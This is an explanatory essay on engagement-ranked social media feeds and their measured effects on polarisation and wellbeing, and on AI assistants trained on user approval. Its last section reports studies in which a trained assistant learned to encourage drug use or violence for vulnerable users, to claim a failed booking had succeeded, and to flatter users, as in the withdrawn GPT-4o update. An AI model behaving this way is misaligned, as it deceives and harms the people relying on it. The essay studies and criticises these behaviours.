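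The data scientists suspected reshares in particular, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them. The ranking system gave a post extra credit for the shares and comments it was predicted to get further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this credit for civic and health information, after tests showed that this reduced the spread of false posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning if it significantly lowered the score that Facebook had introduced to improve wellbeing.

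In 2017 Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. An employee warned at the time that this might favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. That September it cut the weight of the angry face alone to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and according to one document they were as active as before.

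A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people chose "love" far more often than "angry", so the extra weight had mainly promoted affection. The totals support him. At five points per click, 429 million angry clicks a week make about 2.1 billion points, while 11 billion loves make 55 billion. But Facebook ranks individual posts, and the angry clicks clustered on the bad ones, so they could still make a large difference to how those posts ranked. The drop in misinformation after September 2020 fits this explanation but isn't conclusive, because Facebook changed other weights at the same time. Until then, for instance, each single-character comment had counted as 15 likes, and people had been posting them to reach a wider audience.

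Merrill and Oremus also report that scores had no upper limit, a flaw that had little to do with emotion. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion. When the system judged a post harmful, it might cut its score in half, but a post with a billion points would still have enough to reach the top of the feed. Heavy-tailed models predict rare, enormous errors like these, and a penalty designed for ordinary scores was ineffective against them.

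Facebook spokesman Andy Stone responded to the reports by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. That is true, but employees had made the narrower claim in their memos that the change rewarded anger on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He also argued that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits. Leaked documents are a selection, and outsiders cannot check what the rest would add. However, Clegg did not dispute the weights or the findings about what they had promoted.

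### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

Outsiders can also test a ranking system without leaked documents. Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with Twitter (now X), whose algorithm then predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. They recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

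People choose whom they follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. The comparison with recent tweets removes the effect of that choice. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings of the recent tweets were spread.

| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
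| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet from the algorithm was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The differences in partisanship and hostility are smaller but not trivial, because people see such tweets every day. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance and were wrong about one of them. They expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, since a company that tests whether users return should favour pleasant feelings. Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

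The results were similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets, so the readers' politics probably didn't produce them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's effect, because the chronological list also includes tweets by people who have learnt what the algorithm promotes. In a separate audit of Twitter in the same year, Bouchaud and colleagues also found that the algorithm selected more emotional tweets than a chronological list did.

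These figures do not measure X's present system or other platforms. TikTok's algorithm was reported in 2021 to predict how long people would watch. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* cites a study by researchers at University College London and the University of Kent, in which the share of misogynistic content TikTok served to a new account rose fourfold over five days. The rise alone does not show how much of it came from the ranking and how much from what the account had already watched.

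### Watching the loop run

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to observe how a ranking changes as it learns from its users. An audit at one moment cannot show this. Participants in the United States saw ten articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from extreme left to extreme right. They opened one, then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither.

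In a first experiment in 2025, 432 people saw the articles in random order. They were about 9% more likely to open an article than the one just below it, and they preferred articles from their own political position. People at the political extremes would have liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

In a second experiment, the ranking changed as 1,534 people used it. In the neutral version, each click gave an article one point and everybody saw the same list. In the other version, a like or share added another 100 points, and the left, the centre and the right each saw a list that depended only on their own group's actions. A user who likes or shares half of what they open then contributes an average of 51 points per click, compared with 36 for a user who does so 35% of the time. The more extreme users, who had the higher rate, therefore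 had about 1.4 times as much influence on what the rest of their group saw next.

Among both left- and right-leaning users, clicks on extreme articles from their own side rose by about 20%, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Under the neutral rules, centrist articles were the most popular, with an average position of 2.4 out of ten, where 1 is the top. For right-leaning users of the second version, centrist articles fell to 5.5 and extreme-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2. Centrist users did not change their habits significantly.

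The experiment introduced the reward for engagement and the personalised lists together, so it cannot separate their effects. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulations, where personalisation had the larger effect on how far left and right moved apart. They combined the two in the experiment because they interpreted Facebook's 2018 change as having done the same. The direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size, because a reward of 100 points is an extreme setting and the participants were paid to choose one article from a list on topics such as immigration and vaccination. The statistical tests also rely on counting clicks singly or in small groups, because each version ran only three times per topic.

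### Does engagement show what people want?

The usual defence of these systems is that they follow people's *revealed preferences* (what their behaviour suggests they want) rather than their *stated preferences* (what they say they want). On this view, behaviour is better evidence because people may tell a survey that they want documentaries because it sounds good, but they have to give up their own time to watch something. The evidence partly supports this defence. In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological list, and participants in the audit said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all topics. Their stated preferences contradicted the ranking only for political tweets.

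However, different behaviours can suggest different preferences. In March 2012, YouTube's views fell while watch time rose, so the company had to decide whether clicks or watch time revealed what viewers wanted. It did so by asking which programmes people would enjoy, remember and recommend to a friend. Mosseri, the head of the News Feed, also told Worth magazine that Facebook judged its success both by what people do and by what they say.

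Many actions are also ambiguous. The people who scolded BuzzFeed were not asking for more posts of that kind. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face to signal dislike, when doing so made Facebook show them similar posts more often. Parts of the score also have little to do with what the user wants. Meta's list of predictions includes how many further replies a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, and whether the user's reaction will encourage a page to post more, so a user may well see a post because of what it will get other people to do.

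Facebook's removal of the angry reaction's weight in ranking is the most direct test of whether that weight gave people something they wanted. If it had, people should have become less active after the change, but Facebook reported that they did not.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined both kinds of preference in the same people, aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not react to them any more often. One participant recalled liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then getting a flood of similar ones. The final group had only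 20 people, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose reactions and coins agreed, so the study illustrates the gap but does not measure how common it is.

Ranking posts by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it might show them more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues built each participant a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They had fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other side.

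In a study by Kim and colleagues, however, participants arranged posts into an ideal feed for an invented user, and these feeds mixed left and right about as much as a ranking by engagement did. But the researchers had deliberately balanced the pool of 15 posts, and choosing for somebody else probably makes it easier to be fair-minded. On Facebook, stated preferences even reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group, according to work by Agan and colleagues that Milli and colleagues discuss. Milli and colleagues' political result is uncertain too, because half of the 20 tweets came from the engagement algorithm and may have included few civil ones from the other side. When they settled ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, the new list was much less hostile and no longer gave readers extra exposure to their own side.

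## What is known about the harm feeds do to users and politics

A feed can favour angry or partisan posts without those posts harming anyone. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues is good evidence about which posts the algorithm picked, but weaker evidence of harm. Readers' opinion of the other political side dropped slightly, but they were asked for it immediately, so nobody knows whether the drop lasted. To find lasting effects, researchers have to change some people's feeds, leave other people's alone, and compare the two groups later.

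Most of the political experiments measure *affective polarisation*, which means dislike of people who support the other party. Participants usually rate their warmth towards the other side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### The 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments ran on Facebook and Instagram around the US presidential election of November 2020. University researchers designed them with Meta staff. Meta paid for the work and could reject a design on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but the academics decided what the papers said. Participants had an altered feed from 24 September to 23 December.

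*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced some participants' ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, which carries the researchers' press release, gives the changes on Facebook. Political content rose by 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by 69%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. People also spent about a fifth less time on the site than participants who kept the ranked feed. Neither affective polarisation nor disagreement over issues changed significantly, although the researchers had predicted that both would fall.

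Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, the researchers removed all reshared posts, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31% and political news by more than half. Participants ended up knowing less about the news, because reliable reporting also spreads through reshares, but were no less polarised. In the other, the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a further trial in which removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election made no detectable difference to users' polarisation or turnout.

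An experiment may find no significant effect because the effect is too small for it to detect. Cunningham (2023) calculates that the three feed experiments could rule out changes in affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year. The experiments therefore rule out an effect much larger than one year of the national trend. But participants answered the surveys after only six weeks on average, so a smaller effect could still matter if it accumulated.

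Meta's Nick Clegg nevertheless said that the studies showed little evidence that social media causes harmful affective polarisation. Andrew Lensen, a computer scientist whose comments Scimex published, objected that the researchers had made the narrower claim that changing the algorithm for a few months is unlikely to change attitudes.

The participants in Meta's 2020 US election studies were not typical users. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the reshare experiment agreed to take part. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user.

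### What the emergency measures changed

Meta changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta made to the feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

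Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes reduced such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would still have contained about 22% less without them. The changes would therefore explain nearly half of the gap. These assumptions are crude, since the drop began only in November and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

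Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes some of the changes, drawing on a leaked congressional memo he helped write. Facebook demoted posts in proportion to how likely its software rated them to be hate speech or incitement. It also demoted posts whose keywords suggested claims of voter fraud, and publishers with low scores for news quality. Facebook withdrew several of these measures around the end of November and in early December, while the experiment was still running, and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

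If the measures made the ranked feed calmer, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked one. Its finding of no effect on polarisation is then weaker evidence about the ranked feed in an ordinary year.

According to Jackson, the researchers stand by their methods and results and point out that they had warned against simple conclusions. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the original paper said a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

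The argument continued in 2025. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) rejects the charge that academics on the project let Meta control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* answers that dependence on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and criticises the original papers for not mentioning the emergency measures. Such dependence is a weakness, but it does not show that the polarisation result was wrong.

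### Two experiments on X

Researchers have since run two field experiments on X without the company's cooperation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) changed how many hostile posts people saw. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and had a language model check the political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

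The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three days. In one part, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other part, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of the national trend. The margins of error are wide, so each shift could be almost nothing or as much as four to five degrees. Northeastern University gives the effect in the version *Science* published in 2025 as about two points in each direction.

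Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but the researchers could no longer detect these changes in the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. They did not track the change in warmth after that.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but not that ranking by engagement is responsible. In its data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues, however, found that Twitter's algorithm favoured hostility in 2023. Together, the studies make it likely that a feed ranked by engagement increases dislike, though no single experiment has tested every step from the metric to the attitude.

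In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could observe the effects of turning the algorithm off and of turning it on.

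Turning the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in 2020. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithmic feed on moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty.

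Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to people following conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them while it was on. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, which may be why the 2020 experiments detected so little effect after years of ranked feeds.

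People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to what they read. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the result, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

| Experiment | Participants | Duration | Change to the feed | Effect on dislike of the other party |
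|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months, surveyed about halfway | Newest posts first | None detected; limit about 0.03 standard deviations |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | Fewer or more hostile posts | About 2 degrees out of 100 in each direction |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users | 7 weeks | Ranked or chronological | None detected, though policy views shifted when the ranking was turned on |

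### Effects that pass between people

In all these experiments, the researchers changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends and the politicians and newspapers they followed carried on as before. Iyer notes that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. If a friend reshared a furious article because the algorithm had put it at the top of her feed, both groups could see it, and comparing them would miss that part of the algorithm's influence.

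Experiments that compare groups of users can also miss how feeds affect people who write posts for a living. Munger, in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, argues that the largest effect of social media is on these producers, who adjust their work to the response it gets. If the Polish party made its posts harsher after Facebook's 2018 change, as it said, an experiment on its followers would have found harsher posts in both groups' feeds, so comparing the groups would have missed the change.

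Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times as large as the 2020 experiments measured, because they lasted weeks rather than years, changed only part of what people saw, and left the feeds of participants' friends and families unchanged. Twenty times the experiments' upper limit of 0.03 standard deviations is 0.6, more than half of the growth in American polarisation since 1978. Since this multiplies an upper limit by a guess, it shows only that the experiments cannot rule out a large effect.

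Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation in the United States, for several reasons. Polarisation had been growing for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet. Many other countries with social media have not become more polarised. American cable television and talk radio also spread a great deal of partisan material.

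This is better evidence than the multiplication, but it isn't decisive, because social media might affect people who don't use it. For example, a pensioner who has never been online can still watch a television programme about a politician's angry post. Experiments on individual users cannot detect this kind of harm, which falls on parties, newspapers and public debate. Researchers would have to compare whole countries or periods, which also differ in many other ways.

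Platforms also change faster than researchers publish. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of Instagram, which moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, after the experiment there had ended and two years before its results appeared.

### What happens when people quit

Most of the experimental evidence on wellbeing comes from trials in which people stopped using a platform altogether. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. The users' wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. If wellbeing is normally distributed, that gain would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about four places.

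In the same trial, dislike of the other side did not change significantly. An index of political polarisation did fall by 0.16 standard deviations, which is often cited as evidence that Facebook polarises people. But Cunningham found that much of the fall came from one question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant.

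A larger trial followed in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election, while the control group did so for one week. Allcott and colleagues later reported that the longer break improved emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

These improvements are small, and they don't show how much ranking contributes, because someone who leaves Facebook loses the advertisements, the holiday photos and the neighbourhood group as well as the quarrels. Gauthier and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds on X and found no significant effect on life satisfaction. Ranking might still do harm by keeping people on a platform longer, but in 2020, participants with a chronological feed shifted part of the time they saved to TikTok and YouTube.

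### The dispute about teenagers

Both deactivation trials recruited adults, but the most serious claims about wellbeing concern children and teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes the best-known case for large harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Depression, anxiety and self-harm among American teenagers rose sharply in the early 2010s, particularly among girls, at about the time smartphones and social media became part of their daily lives. Haidt finds similar rises in several other countries. He argues that phones took time away from sleep and seeing friends in person, and that girls suffered more from constantly comparing themselves with others.

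His best argument is that a trial on individuals could miss a benefit to the group. A girl who gives up Instagram while her classmates stay may miss invitations and feel lonelier, even if the whole class would be happier without it. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came close to testing this in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They used the fact that Facebook opened to American colleges at different times from 2004, usually to a whole campus at once. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived.

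That finding supports Haidt's view of social media but provides little evidence about the effects of ranking posts by engagement. Facebook had already spread through the colleges when it introduced its News Feed in September 2006. The economists thought the most likely explanation was that students compared themselves unfavourably with one another, which they can do whatever order posts appear in.

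The psychologist Candice Odgers reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024 and argued that it mistakes correlation for cause. She wrote that researchers had looked for the large effects he describes and had found small ones or none. Young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or use it differently, which would produce a correlation even if the platforms did no harm. Odgers supported reforms such as better moderation, but she worried that blaming phones would distract from other causes of distress.

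In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. But their measure combined television, games and social media, and Haidt objects that such averages dilute the stronger association between social media and depression in girls. In its 2023 report *Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population, though the committee did describe specific risks.

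The two sides also interpret the same experiments differently. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in a 2024 review and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments with breaks of a day and experiments with breaks of several weeks. People may feel worse on the first day without their phones and better later, so the two effects could cancel out in the average. The objection is reasonable, but dividing a small set of studies after seeing the results makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

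An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose one teenager in ten loses half a standard deviation of wellbeing and the other nine each gain 0.05 standard deviations. The average falls by only 0.005, which no feasible trial would detect. In a 2020 study, Beyens and colleagues questioned 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day. After passively browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. With so few participants the percentages are uncertain, but the differences between participants suggest that a single average describes teenagers poorly.

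Evidence on the worst outcomes comes from individual cases. In 2022 a London coroner examined the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old with depression who had viewed a large amount of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. He found that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking, and that online material had contributed to her death in more than a minimal way. An inquest into one death cannot establish how many other teenagers are in the same danger.

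### Which harms meet the test

The strongest candidate for a progress trap is the recommendation of self-harm material to vulnerable teenagers. The platforms succeeded in holding attention, the harm was severe, and a coroner found that automated selection had played a part. Abandoning ranked feeds would also cost the companies money, as the drop in time spent in 2020 indicates. No one knows how common such cases are or how many of them a different metric would have prevented.

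Political hostility doesn't meet the test yet. Hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, but the measured change is about two degrees, and nobody knows how long it lasts. Cutting those posts may not even reduce engagement, since Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant loss. Damage to parties and public debate could be much more serious, but the evidence that ranking caused it comes mostly from internal documents and from parties explaining their own behaviour.

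The cause of the change in X users' opinions is clearer. Whether the change counts as harm depends on more than its direction, because a shift to the left would also raise the question of a company's influence over what people believe. It is unclear whether X's algorithm favoured conservative posts because they drew engagement or for some other reason.

The trials show that using Facebook and Instagram slightly reduces adults' wellbeing, but they do not separate the effect of ranking from the effects of everything else on those sites. The decline in teenagers' mental health is serious enough to meet the test, but there is no good evidence that optimising feeds for engagement caused a substantial part of it.

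## AI assistants trained on user approval

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own answers, whereas a feed only chooses among posts that people have already written. Developers train the assistant partly on how much people approve of its answers. If approval is a poor guide to what helps people, the advice itself will be flawed.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Training starts with a language model that has learnt to continue text, much of it from the internet. The developer first has the model imitate good answers that people or other models have written. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual method, the scores predict the choices through this formula:

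P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's score is one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. In the last stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a man asks whether he should give up his job to open a café. Answer A praises his courage, and answer B points out that the rent he mentions is higher than his likely takings. If 60% of raters prefer A, A's score ends up about 0.4 points higher than B's. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.4/β). If β is 0.1 and the odds start even, they rise to more than 50 to 1, so the assistant praises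 the plan about 98% of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred that answer.

In this example the reward model predicts the raters' approval perfectly, but that approval is itself a proxy for helping the man. This differs from the problem Gao and colleagues measured, in which a small reward model diverged from a larger one. The man may not know for a year whether the answer helped him, but a rater judges it within minutes, before anyone has acted on the advice. Immediate approval is a good proxy when the reader can quickly judge the result, as with a translation or a recipe, but not when the answer is advice that people would rather not hear.

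*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of improving the answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined a large set of raters' choices and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred.

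Developers can also add ratings from live users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes these ratings as attractive because they cost nothing, arrive continuously and fit a company's commercial interests. They also add the risk that training can teach an assistant to treat different users differently, because users reveal a great deal in conversation, while the assistant usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

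### An early experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested this risk on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated the users and produced the ratings. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, the assistant encouraged drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that such behaviour was all right. In another setting, the assistant learnt to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed and the user had not seen the failure.

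At first every simulated user rewarded such answers. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% did. The assistant learnt to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety data to the training mix made little difference in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant began talking users out of booking.

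All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist. It does not estimate how many real users would reward harmful answers, or how strongly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and the decision to launch in much more detail.

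OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

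The updated model generally did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody specifically reported.

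OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change in particular, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had just started training the model to score well on those clicks. A model that had learnt to earn approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test.

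The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

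OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Feedback counts for more in training if it reflects long-term satisfaction.
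- Release notes explain known limitations, even for small updates.

The dates and the test results are well documented, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the model with a version trained without the clicks. The update was a proxy failure but did not become a progress trap under the four-part test, because OpenAI could restore the old model within days.

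### How flattering advice affects judgement

Sycophancy was common before that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on every post had blamed the writer, but the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

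The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models could answer only "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", and a coin toss would also have cleared about half the writers. The test cannot distinguish flattery from bad judgement. The results for a third set of statements are more worrying. These statements described actions such as deception and harm to partners, and the models that took a clear position endorsed 47% of them.

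Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the writer, and read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares participants who got the flattering AI with those who did not. The first two rows give points on a scale from 1 to 7.

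| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The drop may have happened partly because the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants called it "fair" and "objective" about as often as they did the other AI.

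The second experiment had no neutral comparison. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. People unsurprisingly preferred praise to condemnation, but they might like a tactful, honest assistant just as much as a flattering one. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they later apologised.

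*Science* published an expanded version in 2026 with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, telling people that the answer came from an AI did not protect them. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who did not take part in the research, compares this pattern with the feedback loops of social media. The comparison fits the commercial incentive, because people rated the flattering chatbot higher and were more likely to say they would return to it, so a company optimising either measure would have chosen it.

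### Emotional use and loneliness

One conversation about one conflict is limited evidence about months of use. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use in two ways. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support, without any person reading them. The study concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT by voice. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed almost none of these cues, but a few had some cues in more than half of their conversations.

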